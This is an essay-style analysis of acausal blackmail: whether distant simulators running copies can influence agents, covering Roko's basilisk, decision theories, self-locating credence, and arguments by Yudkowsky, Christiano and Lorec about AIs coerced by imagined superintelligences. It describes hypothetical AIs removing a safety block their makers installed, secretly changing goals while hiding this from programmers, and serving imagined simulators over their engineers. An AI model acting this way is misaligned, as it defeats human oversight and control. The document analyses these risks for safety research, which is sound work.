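# Whether agents can be influenced by threats from distant simulators or copies

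## What would a threat from a distant simulator be?

In decision theory, acausal blackmail is a supposed threat that works without any contact between the threatener and its target. The threatener can run detailed copies of other minds, but no signal can travel to or from where it is. It copies its target, plans to harm the copies unless they behave as it wishes, and counts on the target to work all this out unaided and comply. Whether such a being could influence anyone depends on both how an agent should choose and what the agent should believe about who and where it is.

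The simulator is the being that runs the copies, and the target is the agent whose behaviour it wants to change. The original is the target outside any simulation. A duplicate is a copy whose experiences and memories are indistinguishable from the original's up to the moment of choice.

### The standard scenario

The details vary from one telling to the next, but the usual story runs like this:

1. The original lives on Earth. It may be a person or an AI system.
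2. In a place with no causal connection to Earth, a simulator runs duplicates of the original, say a million of them. Each duplicate seems to itself to be living on Earth.
3. The simulator wants the original to do something, call it X. (X might be building a machine that would pursue the simulator's goals on Earth.) It adopts a rule: harm every duplicate that fails to do X, and spare every duplicate that does it. The duplicates are hostages.
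4. On Earth, the original comes to suspect that the simulator exists, and it forms a view about what X is.
5. The original notices that a duplicate would be thinking exactly these thoughts. It concludes that it cannot tell whether it is the original or one of the million.
6. It does X, in case it is a hostage. In a variant, the original feels sure of who it is but cares about the hostages, and does X because they will do whatever it does.

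The simulator can hurt only the duplicates, not the original. The duplicates' actions are useless to the simulator because a simulated machine changes nothing on Earth. The plan therefore depends on whether the prospect of harm to the duplicates can influence the original, and the simulator will never find out whether it did.

In a kidnapping, the family receives a note demanding money, hears the kidnapper on the telephone, and sees a photograph of the child that shows he can do what he threatens. They may doubt that he means it, but they have observed the demand, the threatener and the means of punishment. The original in the scenario has observed none of these. Nobody has told it what X is, it has never detected a simulator, and it has never seen a duplicate or a machine that could run one. An ordinary threat can still work when one of these parts is hidden. An anonymous letter hides its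 sender, and a gangster who remarks that a shop would burn easily leaves his demand unspoken. But in both cases the victim reasons from something observable that the threatener did.

### Isolation and duplication

A simulator and the original are causally isolated if neither can affect the other. Great distance alone doesn't guarantee this, because it may only delay an effect. An event today at a star ten light-years away can't affect Earth for ten years, but it can after that. Some galaxies, however, are so far away, and the space in between is expanding so fast, that light leaving them now will never reach Earth. Since no signal travels faster than light, nothing happening there now can ever affect Earth. Separate universes, if they exist, would be a clearer case of isolation because no path through space would connect them.

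The condition requires that neither party can affect the other, and some well-known cases meet only half of it. A being in the far future cannot affect people alive now, but they can affect it, for instance by helping to build it or refusing to.

The philosopher Adam Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), describes people in subjectively indistinguishable states as having the same apparent memories and experiences that feel the same. A duplicate's memories can be merely apparent, since a duplicate of a person created this morning would seem to remember a childhood it never had, though the memories may accurately record someone else's. Elga compares this to a person who has received transplanted memories, including one of holding a one-eyed teddy bear. That person should be confident that someone once held such a bear, and equally confident of never having held it.

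The surroundings have to match as well. If the original looks out of the window at a street and the copy sees a blank wall, the copy is no longer a duplicate. The definition doesn't specify what a duplicate is made of. It could be a body in a replica of the original's house, or a running program if programs can have experiences, which the simulation version of the story assumes. The match only has to last until the choice is made. After that, the simulator can treat the duplicate however it likes, and the duplicate's history diverges from the original's.

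### Self-locating belief and three ways of choosing

Ann is staying in a hotel where the heating pipes wake her at three in the morning and again at five. By five she has forgotten the first waking, and she knows that this always happens. Lying in the dark, she can know the whole history of the night and still not know whether it is three or five now. She lacks a self-locating belief, which is a belief about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world as a whole is like. Her credence, or degree of belief expressed as a probability, might be one half for each hour. Elga describes a similar case, in which a man called O'Leary spends the night locked in the trunk of his car and wakes at 1:00 and at 2:00. Elga makes the idea exact with "centered worlds", which are possible worlds with one individual and one time marked. Unlike someone ignorant of history, Ann knows which world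 is actual, but she is unsure which time to mark in it.

In the morning both twins want a shower, but the boiler can't heat enough water for two long ones. Each twin would enjoy a long shower more than a short one, whatever her sister does, but both are better off if they take two short showers than two long ones. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The LessWrong wiki page *Roko's basilisk* illustrates that game with sums of money, which can serve here as units of comfort. Two short showers are worth 10 to each twin, and two long ones are worth 1 to each. If only one twin takes a long shower, she gets 15 and her sister gets nothing.

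Causal decision theory is the rule that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Ann's choice does not cause Beth's. Let q be Ann's credence that Beth will take a short shower. A long shower is then worth 15q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 14q, to Ann, and a short one is worth 10q. The long shower is worth 1 + 4q more, so it is the better choice whatever q is. Beth reasons the same way, and both end up with 1. LessWrong's editors call this the most popular theory among working decision theorists, though its critics most dislike its verdict in cases like this one.

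Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things are. Suppose Ann knows that she and Beth make the same choice nine times in ten. Her taking a short shower is then evidence that Beth is taking one too, and its expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The expected value of a long shower is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.4. Ann therefore takes the short shower, and she would do so as long as the twins' choices matched more than 62.5% of the time.

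Logical decision theory is a family of rules under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every instance of its own decision procedure. The family includes functional decision theory, timeless decision theory (by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the community blog LessWrong) and updateless decision theory (by the cryptographer Wei Dai). Two pocket calculators show the same answer to the same sum although they are not connected. This is a logical correlation, a match between outcomes that depend on the same or similar computations. If Ann's and Beth's reasoning are the same computation, the only possible results are 10 each or 1 each, so Ann takes the short shower. *Roko's basilisk* says that this sort of cooperation under timeless decision theory requires both players to use the theory and both to know that they do. If Beth turns on the tap without thinking, Ann has no such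 reason to hold back.

Evidential and logical decision theorists agree about the showers, but not about every case. Suppose that people coming down with a cold tend to crave long showers. On the simplest reading of the evidential rule, a long shower is bad news about Ann's health, which counts against taking the shower. A logical decision theorist ignores this evidence, because whether Ann has a cold is not an output of her reasoning.

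### Where the debate came from

Elga's 2004 paper describes a threat made through a duplicate, years before the idea became famous, though in his case the captors send their target a letter, so he knows who they are and what they want. In 2007 a blogger suggested threatening a hostile AI in the same way, by persuading it that it may be living in a simulation whose controller will reward it for treating people well and punish it for treating them badly. The blogger gave the plan a small chance of working, and in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) credited Elga with a similar approach that used humans instead of AIs. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko described a threat made by an AI instead of against one. He imagined a future superintelligent AI built to carry out what humanity would want on fuller reflection. Such an AI would want to exist as early as possible, and so, he wrote, it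 "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about the risks to humanity's survival and gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. Its most likely targets would be people who had thought about the argument, which is why the argument was later called "Roko's basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Roko meant this as a reason never to build an AI of that kind.

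LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* reconstructs the argument as one in which the AI can influence people through a logical decision theory and knowledge of source code. An earlier agent who knows exactly how a later agent works also knows what it would do to those who disappoint it. This mechanism does not require hostages, and the isolation is only one-way, since the people Roko had in mind could help or hinder the AI's creation. His case is therefore related to the standard scenario but different from it, and an objection to one may not apply to the other.

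Yudkowsky replied with an angry comment, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. The ban spread the idea much further than the post had. *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" in 2014, and The Conversation published *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*. Outsiders inferred that LessWrong's users believed the argument, but LessWrong's editors say most users had rejected it from the start. The editors aren't neutral, but they quote Yudkowsky's comment at length, and people could easily read it in opposite ways. He warned readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive, but he also doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew the necessary detail. He later explained on Reddit that he had thought Roko's own version was obviously wrong, but had worried that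 some variant of it might be harmful.

### Four things "influence" could mean

Much of the disagreement since then comes from the word "influence", which covers at least four relations. The twins' hotel has examples of them all.

When Beth bangs on a pipe and Ann hears it, Ann receives a signal, because Beth's action changed Ann's experience. In the simulator scenario, the signal would be a message, meaning an experience the target has because the simulator chose to produce it. The message could be a hint, as long as the simulator really produced it.

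Now suppose Ann hears nothing, but guesses that Beth would hate a cold shower and keeps her own short out of kindness. Ann is thinking about Beth, but she would have done the same if Beth had checked out an hour earlier. Similarly, a target that imagines a simulator and tries to please it may be changing its behaviour because of its own guess.

An agent's uncertainty about its own situation can also change what it does. If Ann wakes and cannot tell whether it is three or five o'clock, she might lay out her clothes in case it is five, even though nobody has told her to. Likewise, a target that is unsure whether it is the original or a duplicate might do X in case it is a duplicate.

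Finally, the twins may both turn off the tap after three minutes because they reason alike, without either making the other do it. The choices of the original and its duplicates match for the same reason, and would match just as closely if the simulator had no wishes and ran the duplicates out of curiosity.

The arguments for and against acausal blackmail depend on keeping these relations separate. Proving that the original and its duplicates must choose alike doesn't establish whether they will all do X or all refuse. A target can have excellent reasons to doubt that it is the original and still have no idea what the simulator wants from it. Showing that no signal can pass between the simulator and the target rules out messages, but the target could still frighten itself into doing X.

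## Can a message reach an agent cut off from its sender, or that agent's exact duplicate?

In September 2024 the LessWrong user Lorec claimed in a short post, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, that distant superintelligences will by default exploit any AI system whose designers took too little care. A commenter asked how the threatened AI would find out what such a superintelligence wanted. Lorec answered that the AI would pick up on hints, as people do with someone who isn't being honest with them. Lorec didn't recommend trying this, because the many traditional tales about bargaining with demons tend to end badly.

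The commenter replied that no hint could arrive. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The original is causally isolated from the simulator, so none of its experiences can be a message from the simulator.
2. Up to the moment of choice, a duplicate has the same experiences as the original.
3. So a duplicate doesn't receive a message before it chooses either.
4. So anyone who really does receive a hint before choosing is neither the original nor a duplicate of it.
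5. Such a being lives in a simulation, and is simply at the mercy of whoever runs it.

A being in that last position knows who it is and can weigh its captor's demands by ordinary causal reasoning, like a prisoner who has received a note from the jailer. The commenter concluded that "acausal decision theory is not relevant" to it. Without hints, the target may still wonder whether it is a hostage, but nobody has told it what the captor demands. The argument therefore challenges acausal blackmail whether or not the target receives hints.

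This argument does not apply to Elga's case because the captors are not isolated from their target. Their letter reaches both the original and the duplicate, so the two still match after reading it.

Lorec asked in response whether the commenter found the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument unconvincing. As Lorec summarises that argument elsewhere, future humans will die off early, decide not to run detailed simulations of their own history, or run many of them. If they run many, most people with lives like ours are in one. Lorec meant that a superintelligent AI would probably give this argument some weight, as many people do. The commenter did not dispute this, and did not rule out that people live in a simulation. But the people running a simulation can contact its inhabitants whenever they like, so Bostrom's argument doesn't explain how a simulator could get a message to an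 original that is not in its simulation.

### What a simulator can do to a duplicate

At first, it seems hasty to conclude that the duplicate receives no message just because the original receives none. The simulator controls the duplicate's surroundings, so in one sense everything the duplicate sees comes from the simulator. Why doesn't all of it count as a message?

Suppose the original walks past a billboard on which a construction firm has printed BUILD IT NOW. Its duplicate must see the same words. The simulator produced the duplicate's billboard but couldn't choose the wording, because it had already decided to make a faithful copy. Even a simulator that wanted the target to knock something down would have to show the duplicate BUILD IT NOW. It could express its own wish only by changing what the copy sees, and then the copy would no longer be a duplicate.

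A simulator that knew of many possible originals might try to get around this by copying only people who happened to have walked past a billboard that suited its plans. Its wishes would then help explain why all its duplicates had read the billboard. But the original would still have read it because of a construction firm, whatever the simulator wanted. The simulator would also need to know who on Earth had read what, which is hard for a being that can't observe Earth.

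A simulator can change anything the duplicate doesn't notice. It can run the duplicate on unfamiliar hardware, pause the program for a century between two thoughts, save a backup every second, or record the duplicate's reasoning and study it. It can leave the room next door unfinished as long as the duplicate never opens the door. The published comments *notes on can you control the past* use a similar standard for two physical copies of a person, whose rooms have to be "identical enough that you're going to make the same observations" for as long as the thought experiment lasts. The rooms can differ in many ways, but none of the permitted differences can give the copies a hint, because the copies don't notice them.

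Now suppose the choice is made at ten o'clock, and at nine the simulator makes the duplicate's desk lamp blink out a demand in Morse code. The original's lamp burns steadily. From nine o'clock the two have different evidence, and at ten they will be making different decisions, because only the duplicate is deciding how to respond to a blinking lamp.

Near-copies can make the same choice without having the same experiences. A copy of Ann who woke up in different-coloured slippers, for example, would probably still make Ann's choice about the shower. But this doesn't make a hint useful to the simulator, who sends it to change what the copy does. If the hint makes the copy comply when it would otherwise have refused, the copy's choice no longer matches the original's, because the original saw nothing and still refuses. If the hint doesn't change the copy's choice, the simulator had no reason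 to send it.

A hint can even reassure the original. Suppose the simulator runs 1,000 copies and makes every copy's lamp blink. An original that knew of this plan could see that its own lamp was steady and rule out being any of the 1,000. If only half the copies' lamps blink, the original can't rule out being one of the 500 that also see a steady lamp. Each copy the simulator contacts is one fewer that the original might be, so the original is most uncertain of who it is when the simulator contacts none of them.

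The simulator therefore has to wait until the duplicate has chosen before giving any reward or punishment. It can announce itself then, but that is too late to affect the choice.

A simulator that wants a target to do something slow has trouble timing its punishments. Suppose the target needs ten years to build a machine and decides every Monday whether to continue. If the simulator punishes each duplicate as soon as it skips a week, a target that skips a Monday and suffers nothing learns that it isn't one of those duplicates, so it has less reason to fear skipping the next one. To keep up the pressure, the simulator would have to wait until after the last decision that matters before punishing any lapses. For those ten years, its duplicates would have the same experiences as if nobody were ever going to punish them.

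### How strong is the evidence of an apparent hint?

The commenter wrote that a being that receives hints is "definitely" in a simulation, provided that it isn't just imagining them. With that condition, the claim follows from the definitions, because an isolated original can't receive a real hint. But the target can't tell whether an apparent hint is real. If the radio seems to speak its name and tell it to build the machine, the cause could be a simulator, a prankster, a dream or a misheard advertisement.

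To update on the experience using Bayes' rule, the target multiplies its earlier credence in each possibility by the chance of having the experience if that possibility were true, then compares the products. Let s be the credence that the simulator exists, and N the number of copies it would run, all of which hear the radio speak. Let q be the chance that an original has the same experience by accident or imagination. Assuming the simulator exists, the target gives equal credence to being the original and to being each of the N copies.

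| Possibility | Credence beforehand | Chance of the experience | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No simulator; the target is the original | 1 − s | q | q(1 − s) |
| A simulator exists; the target is the original | s/(N + 1) | q | qs/(N + 1) |
| A simulator exists; the target is a copy | sN/(N + 1) | 1 | sN/(N + 1) |

When s is small, the products for the original add up to nearly q, so the odds that the target is a copy are about sN/(N + 1) to q.

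If a target gives the simulator one chance in a million (s = 10⁻⁶), believes it would run 1,000 copies, and thinks that one original in ten thousand would have such an experience anyway (q = 10⁻⁴), the odds that the target is a copy are about 1 to 100. Even after hearing a voice on the radio call it by name and demand a machine, it should be about 99% confident that it is the original. If it had instead started with a credence of one in a hundred (s = 10⁻²), the odds would be about 100 to 1, and it should be about 99% confident that it is a copy. Neither target should be certain, and they disagree only because they started with different credences about the simulator.

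Running more copies hardly changes these figures. The fraction N/(N + 1) is one half for a single copy and never exceeds 1, so going from one copy to a million at most doubles the odds. This assumes that s stays the same however many copies the simulator would run. On some theories of self-locating belief, one should instead think a world more likely the more beings in one's own position it contains. The odds are then about sN to q. For the target that began at one in a million, this turns odds of 100 to 1 against being a copy into 10 to 1 in favour.

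The table also favors the simulator hypothesis by assuming that a simulator would send this particular hint. A simulator might send a message through the radio, the lamp or a crossword, and it might want any number of things. If the target thinks a simulator would have only a 1 in 100 chance of using these words in this way, the odds of 100 to 1 fall to even.

The more striking the hint, the lower q is. Suggestive billboards are common, so q is high and seeing one is very weak evidence of being in a simulation. But if the stars rearranged themselves into a sentence, and an original would see that by accident or in a delusion only once in a million million times (q = 10⁻¹²), then even the target that began at one in a million should put the odds of being in a simulation at about a million to one. A simulator willing to be this blatant can therefore convince its copies that they are in a simulation.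 But the more convincing the sign, the fewer originals will ever have a matching experience, and the simulator hopes to influence an original.

Some originals will have a matching experience by luck. If q is one in ten thousand, about one original in ten thousand will hear the demand on its radio. If that original started with s at one in a hundred, it should conclude that it is almost certainly a copy. It would be wrong even though its reasoning was sound, and it might well start building the machine. The commenter's argument doesn't rule this out, because its conclusion is about where real hints can go, and this original hasn't received one. Its radio would have made the same noises if the simulator had wanted a garden instead of a machine.

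The same arithmetic applies to the story at the centre of Lorec's post, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*. Yudkowsky had suggested building an early, limited AI with an "epistemic exclusion", a block that stops it from thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI's job might be as narrow as putting two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to their cells. In the story, such an AI reads Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, in which hackers hunt a mysterious figure whose slow replies suggest that he is signalling from beyond Earth. The AI then notices the block in its own mind. The block seems to be the well-meant work of its makers, but the AI suspects that alien superintelligences posing as humanity put it there. It feels obliged to remove the block and does so.

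An isolated superintelligence can't install anything in an AI on Earth, so the suspicion only makes sense if the AI suspects it is in a simulation. The block is very weak evidence for that. The makers meant to install it, so an original would almost certainly have it, and with q close to 1, noticing the block should barely change the AI's confidence that it is the original. Vinge's villain is not a precedent, because his replies do arrive. An AI might still remove the block because it reasons badly or because the block interferes with its work, so Lorec's practical worry about such safeguards could still hold. The post acknowledges that it offers only one scenario and that there are obvious objections to generalising from it.

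### Conversations between isolated universes

The messages discussed so far travel from the simulator to the target, but some writers think that two minds could hold a conversation without anything travelling between them. *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander published on April Fools' Day, is partly about bargains between superintelligent AIs in separate universes. As Heinen (2022) describes the scheme, each AI simulates all the other universes and can predict their every move. It negotiates with the simulations inside its own universe and acts on the result, so the AIs reach terms "without directly communicating". Heinen questions whether the universes would be causally closed, and points out that Alexander simply assumes it.

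But if they are closed, would the negotiations amount to indirect communication? A question posted on LessWrong raises this in a purer form. It describes two isolated universes, each with one complicated conscious creature, here called Ivo and Mara. Ivo's universe also contains a simpler creature that stands in for Mara, and Mara's contains one that stands in for Ivo. The poster supposes that theorems show a stand-in always gives the same output as the creature it stands in for when both get the same input. The complicated minds have extra structure that they may be able to feel but that never affects what they say. Ivo talks to Mara's stand-in while Mara talks to Ivo's, and the two conversations are the same word for word. The poster was inclined to say that somebody was communicating across the gap, but wasn't sure whether it was Ivo and Mara or their stand-ins.

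One reader thought it reasonable to say that the creatures were communicating acausally, and that the physics in the story was unnecessary. Another said that Ivo was talking only to the stand-in, even if its words matched Mara's perfectly. This reader also doubted that the match could last, because Ivo and Mara are affected by their surroundings. If a noise in the street interrupts Mara in mid-sentence, her stand-in has to hear the same noise at the same moment, or the conversations will stop matching. The blinking lamp causes the same problem for a duplicate.

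The poster answered that the two universes might once have been a single universe that split into symmetrical halves, which would make the streets equally noisy on both sides. This explanation is coherent and keeps the universes isolated, since neither half can affect the other after the split. But the match then comes from a shared past, just as two people who buy the same newspaper in different towns read the same headlines without communicating.

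Mara can't tell Ivo a fact about her universe unless his universe already contains it. Suppose she wants to tell him that it is snowing outside her window, and says so. If it is also snowing outside her stand-in's window, the stand-in says the same, and Ivo hears a true report of Mara's weather. He could have learned this by looking out of his own window, given that he already knows the universes match. If it is raining on his side, the stand-in says "rain", and Ivo hears nothing about Mara's snow.

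For a sender to signal a receiver, the receiver's experience must change if the sender does something different. A match between what one side says and the other hears is not enough. Beth's bang on the hotel pipe passes this test. The two calculators fail it, because pressing a different key on one doesn't change the other's display. A more surprising example is entangled particles, whose measured properties can be correlated over any distance. A LessWrong user arguing with Lorec about quantum mechanics brought up the no-communication theorem, which shows that nobody can use this correlation to send a message, because nothing an experimenter does to one particle changes the odds of each result at the other.

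A logical decision theorist may say that Mara can vary what Ivo hears, because if she and her stand-in run the same computation, her decision to answer "yes" in effect decides the stand-in's answer too. This is true in a special sense, but the shared computation can respond only to information they both have. If she adopts the policy of saying "yes" when it snows and "no" when it rains, her stand-in will follow the same policy but apply it to Ivo's weather rather than hers. The correlation may give the two sides a reason to cooperate, as it did for the twins, but it can't carry information from one to the other.

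Another reader of the LessWrong question went further and called acausal communication a contradiction in terms. In this reader's example, someone is still unsure whether a claim is true after long reflection, and creates a mind to ask about it. Some possible minds would say yes and others no. If the person chooses a mind according to their existing beliefs about which minds exist, the answer adds nothing to those beliefs on average. If they choose any other way, the answers will mislead them in a predictable direction. Either way, the new mind provides no information about which kind of world they are in.

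This reader allowed one exception, in which somebody who doesn't know the millionth digit of pi builds a mind that will work it out. But this is just a long way of computing the digit, and the builder learns it by ordinary causal means from something in their own universe. The poster replied that the exception covers more than it seems to. Some facts can't be predicted without running the process that produces them, and a stand-in might be a simplified model that makes the process short enough to run. By questioning the stand-in, Ivo could then learn a new fact about Mara's universe, namely how she would answer a question that nobody in his universe had ever considered. The poster was happy to call this communication, on a broad definition that leaves out causation.

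That seems right as far as it goes. People can learn things by thinking, and a simulation is a way of thinking. But Ivo learns about Mara only if he can trust the stand-in to be faithful. In the story he can, because the poster has supplied the theorems and told the creatures the relevant background facts in advance. Someone who merely suspects that a distant mind exists has none of this. He would have to guess what the mind is like and build the stand-in to fit, so he would learn only what follows from his guess.

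Suppose Ivo fears a hostile simulator and writes a program to play its part. When he runs the program, it outputs an explicit demand that he build a machine or see his duplicates suffer. This demand reaches him causally, from the computer on his own desk. If the real simulator exists and discovers something in its own universe that makes it lose interest in machines, Ivo's program will still output the same demand.

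## Can the target's own reasoning take the place of a message?

Ivo's program can't carry a demand from the simulator, but if he happened to guess correctly what the simulator was like, the program would print the demand that the simulator would have sent. People often act on demands that nobody has voiced. A new clerk who has never met the shop's owner can work out that the owner would want the till locked at night, and lock it. So a defender of acausal blackmail can accept that no hint will ever arrive and reply that the target doesn't need one, because the target can work out for itself that the simulator exists, what the simulator is doing and what it wants.

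Yudkowsky (2016) develops a reply of this kind in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. In his version, the target is an AI with a weakness that comes from a sensible-looking design.

### From keystrokes to simulators

Engineers who want an AI to do what they mean, even when they type something slightly different, might design it to identify its programmers, model them, and care about what they wanted. When the AI receives the instruction "tidy the lab", it tries to infer who typed it and why. Its goals then depend on its beliefs about what caused its experiences, as well as on the experiences themselves.

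The trouble starts when such an AI begins to think about distant superintelligences:

1. The AI considers that a superintelligence somewhere far away may want to control what happens around Earth.
2. It concludes that this simulator would run many copies of it, or many AIs that it couldn't distinguish from itself by introspection.
3. It revises its view of what is causing its experiences. If it gives equal credence to being each of these AIs (a disputed step), the likeliest source of the keystrokes is now a simulator's machinery and not a programmer in an office.
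4. Its goals refer to whoever is behind the keystrokes, so it starts to serve the simulator's purposes.

Yudkowsky expects this to work by default under three conditions. First, the AI must reason about the causes of its experiences by "naturalized induction" or something similar. This means it treats itself as a physical part of the world it is learning about, so it has to work out where in that world its thinking takes place. Second, it must think that distant superintelligences probably use a logical decision theory and care about what happens in Earth's future light cone, the region of space and time that events here could affect. Third, it must have goals that can be redirected by changing its beliefs about its surroundings.

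The third condition suggests a safeguard. Engineers could give the AI a stop signal that halts it whatever it believes about the signal's source, even if it is sure that a simulator sent it. The engineers can always send this signal.

One reader asked whether the article was about coercing the AI's behaviour or determining its environment. The simulator can't reword what appears on the duplicate's screen, just as it couldn't reword the billboard. It can only change what lies behind the screen, such as who really typed the words and what that person really wants. The AI can't observe these facts, so they affect its behaviour only if it guesses them. If it decides that its programmers are puppets of a being that loves paperclips, the idea of paperclips came from its own reasoning.

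A companion article, Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, treats blackmail as a separate danger. In its example, an AI models a paperclip-loving superintelligence and concludes that it will do something terrible unless the AI immediately changes its goals to filling the universe with paperclips and hides the change from its programmers. This AI may have no doubts about who its programmers are, but it too has to work out for itself what is being demanded, and none of Yudkowsky's three conditions explains how it would identify the right demand.

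### Why would the simulator run any duplicates?

Yudkowsky concedes that the immediate harm comes from the AI's own model of distant superintelligences, not from the superintelligences themselves. This raises the question of why a simulator would devote any resources to duplicates.

A simulator that follows causal decision theory wouldn't run duplicates to influence Earth, because nothing it does can affect Earth and the duplicates would waste computing power. An AI that understood this would expect no duplicates. A simulator that follows a logical decision theory might run them. Suppose the AI predicts the simulator's decision by going through the same reasoning as the simulator. The decision and the prediction then match, like the displays of the two calculators, and the simulator treats its decision as also setting the AI's prediction. It runs the duplicates as if this would make the AI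 expect them, and the AI, knowing that the simulator reasons this way, does expect them.

Suppose running the duplicates uses 1 unit of the simulator's resources, and control of Earth's future is worth 1,000,000 units to it. Let a be the chance that the AI complies if the simulator decides to run them, and b the chance if it decides not to. The duplicates are worth running if (a − b) × 1,000,000 is greater than 1. If the simulator is a causal decision theorist, it treats a and b as equal because its decision can't affect the AI, so the duplicates are never worth running. If it is a logical decision theorist and the AI has an accurate model of it, a might be 0.5 and b might be 0. The expected gain would then be 500,000 units, so the duplicates would be worth running.

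But now suppose the AI simply assumes that powerful aliens run duplicates, as a child might assume that all kings live in castles. It would make this assumption whatever the simulator decided, so a and b are equal again, and even a logical decision theorist has no reason to pay. The correlation exists only if the AI's prediction depends on the reasoning that the simulator actually uses. (Yudkowsky adds that a simulator would prefer the AI to expect duplicates that it never had to run.)

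Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, can involve a causal link that a distant simulator lacks. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it predicts that the participant will take only that box and leave a second one containing a smaller sum. Suppose it makes the prediction by simulating the participant's thoughts. As *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) points out, a participant who is the simulation has a causal effect on whether the money goes into the real box. The simulated choice therefore affects what the real participant wins. A distant simulator can't put anything into a box on Earth, whatever its duplicates choose, so it has to rely on the correlation alone.

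An AI on Earth might predict a mind far more capable than itself well enough to answer some questions about it. A beginner at chess can predict that a grandmaster will beat her without being able to predict any of the moves. Similarly, an AI might argue in general terms that a being with a lot to gain and plenty of computing power would run duplicates. Working out what this particular being wants done on Earth is harder, because it is more like predicting the moves.

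### If the target's model is wrong

Suppose there is no simulator, but the AI imagines one, decides that it is itself probably a duplicate, and starts obeying the programmers it has imagined. Its engineers have lost control of it, but nobody else has gained control. Or suppose a simulator exists and wants gardens, but the AI builds machines because it has imagined a simulator that wants machines.

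In both cases Yudkowsky is right that the AI has a fault an engineer should want to fix, but no distant being has influenced anyone. A simulator can have some influence, in the logical decision theorist's sense, only if the AI's model of it is accurate because the model reproduces the simulator's reasoning. If the model is accurate by luck, the AI would have done the same thing even if the simulator had reasoned differently.

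In the comments on Yudkowsky's article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano treats the problem as a failure of learning. In what he calls the weak regime, the AI makes a few errors because of its beliefs about simulations. People can limit the total damage by correcting each error, although the errors might affect all of the AI's prediction systems at once and last until somebody intervenes. In the strong regime, the AI is, say, 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation, and it could make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano hopes that after a hundred wrong predictions that a simulator will reveal itself, an AI would learn to stop expecting it.

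How fast the AI learns depends on how often it expects simulators to reveal themselves. A credence of 99.999% that it is in a simulation means odds of 99,999 to 1. If the AI expects a simulator to reveal itself after half of all important choices, each uneventful choice halves those odds, and after 17 of them the AI thinks it probably isn't in a simulation. If it expects a revelation after only one choice in a thousand, it needs about 11,500 uneventful choices to reach the same conclusion. A simulator could also make uneventful choices useless as evidence. In an argument quoted in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wei Dai points out that a simulator can stop each simulation some time after interfering, then use the computer to start a new one from the original's present state. Many duplicates would then remember the same long, uneventful history as the original.

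One reply to Christiano is that the AI's belief may not be an error. If the AI gives in only when it correctly predicts that a simulator is running millions of duplicates of it, a simulator that wants it to give in has a reason to run them, and simulating early AIs would take very few resources. A safeguard that removes only false beliefs wouldn't help, because the simulator could make the belief true. The reply is right about the belief that the duplicates exist. But the AI on Earth also believes that it is probably one of them, and that belief is false however many there are. The AI can't discover the mistake by checking its reasoning, because the duplicates reason in the same way and reach the same conclusion correctly.

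How confident an AI should be also depends on its starting credences. An idealised method called Solomonoff induction gives a starting credence to every computer program that could generate the reasoner's observations, and halves it for each extra binary digit, or bit, in the program's length. Christiano argued in 2016 that this method might favour programs that describe simulators. A program that picks out an observer on the real Earth has to specify the laws of physics and then locate the observer among all the stars and dust clouds. A program that picks out a duplicate has to specify the simulator's universe and then locate the duplicate there. Locating the duplicate may take fewer bits, because simulators would copy only beings that make important decisions. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose this saves 30 bits and the simulator's universe takes 20 more bits to describe than ours.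 The simulated version is then 10 bits shorter, which makes it 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as probable. If the simulator's universe takes 40 more bits instead, the original is favoured by the same factor.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* finds no obvious logical flaw in this argument, but guesses that it fails in practice. The simulator's universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and contain enough computing power for a huge number of simulations. Its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about other universes, and our universe would have to be one that a computer could simulate. The article also attributes the problem to Solomonoff induction giving too little probability to the possibility that it is running on a computer inside the world it is predicting. When it finds itself "inside of a robot", it therefore takes strange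 explanations too seriously. In Yudkowsky's first condition, the weakness comes from nearly the opposite approach, naturalized induction, which treats the reasoner as part of the world. Both arguments could be sound, but if so, changing how an AI thinks about its place in the world may only replace one weakness with another.

### Good behaviour without a simulator

A belief about simulators could also change the behaviour of beings who aren't simulated. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, imagines a hierarchy of civilisations, each simulated by the one below it, except for the "basement" civilisation at the bottom, which isn't simulated. If nobody can be sure of being in the basement, everybody has to consider that simulators may reward or punish them, perhaps by moral standards. Even the basement civilisation may therefore have a reason to behave ethically. Knowing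 this gives everyone else a stronger reason to do so, and so on, in what Bostrom calls "a truly virtuous circle".

Nobody is simulating the basement civilisation, so no simulator can be influencing it. It behaves well because it is uncertain about its own position and has guessed what simulators would want. If it had guessed that they wanted entertainment, it might have fought more wars. Bostrom expects the belief that one is in a simulation to have little practical effect. He thinks the best way to learn how the simulators have arranged our world is to study it in the ordinary way, and that the belief shouldn't stop anyone from making plans for tomorrow.

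Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* assumes that the simulator, a merged superintelligence, has values identical to the moral law. It might simulate people as they die to reward them for having been good. People who predicted this might try to please it by behaving well. They could work out its wishes by doing moral philosophy, but only because Alexander equates those wishes with morality.

Some writers want to use such beliefs to control AI systems. *Message to Any Future AI* proposes leaving texts for a future AI to read, some meant to make it wonder whether it is in a simulation that tests its benevolence. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes teaching AIs that the universe is a simulation whose operator needs humanity as a source of training data. The AIs would also be taught that the operator sees everything and might end the simulation, along with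 them, if humanity stopped being useful. In both proposals, people deliver a message by ordinary causal means. An AI that knew why they had sent it would have little reason to treat it as evidence about simulators.

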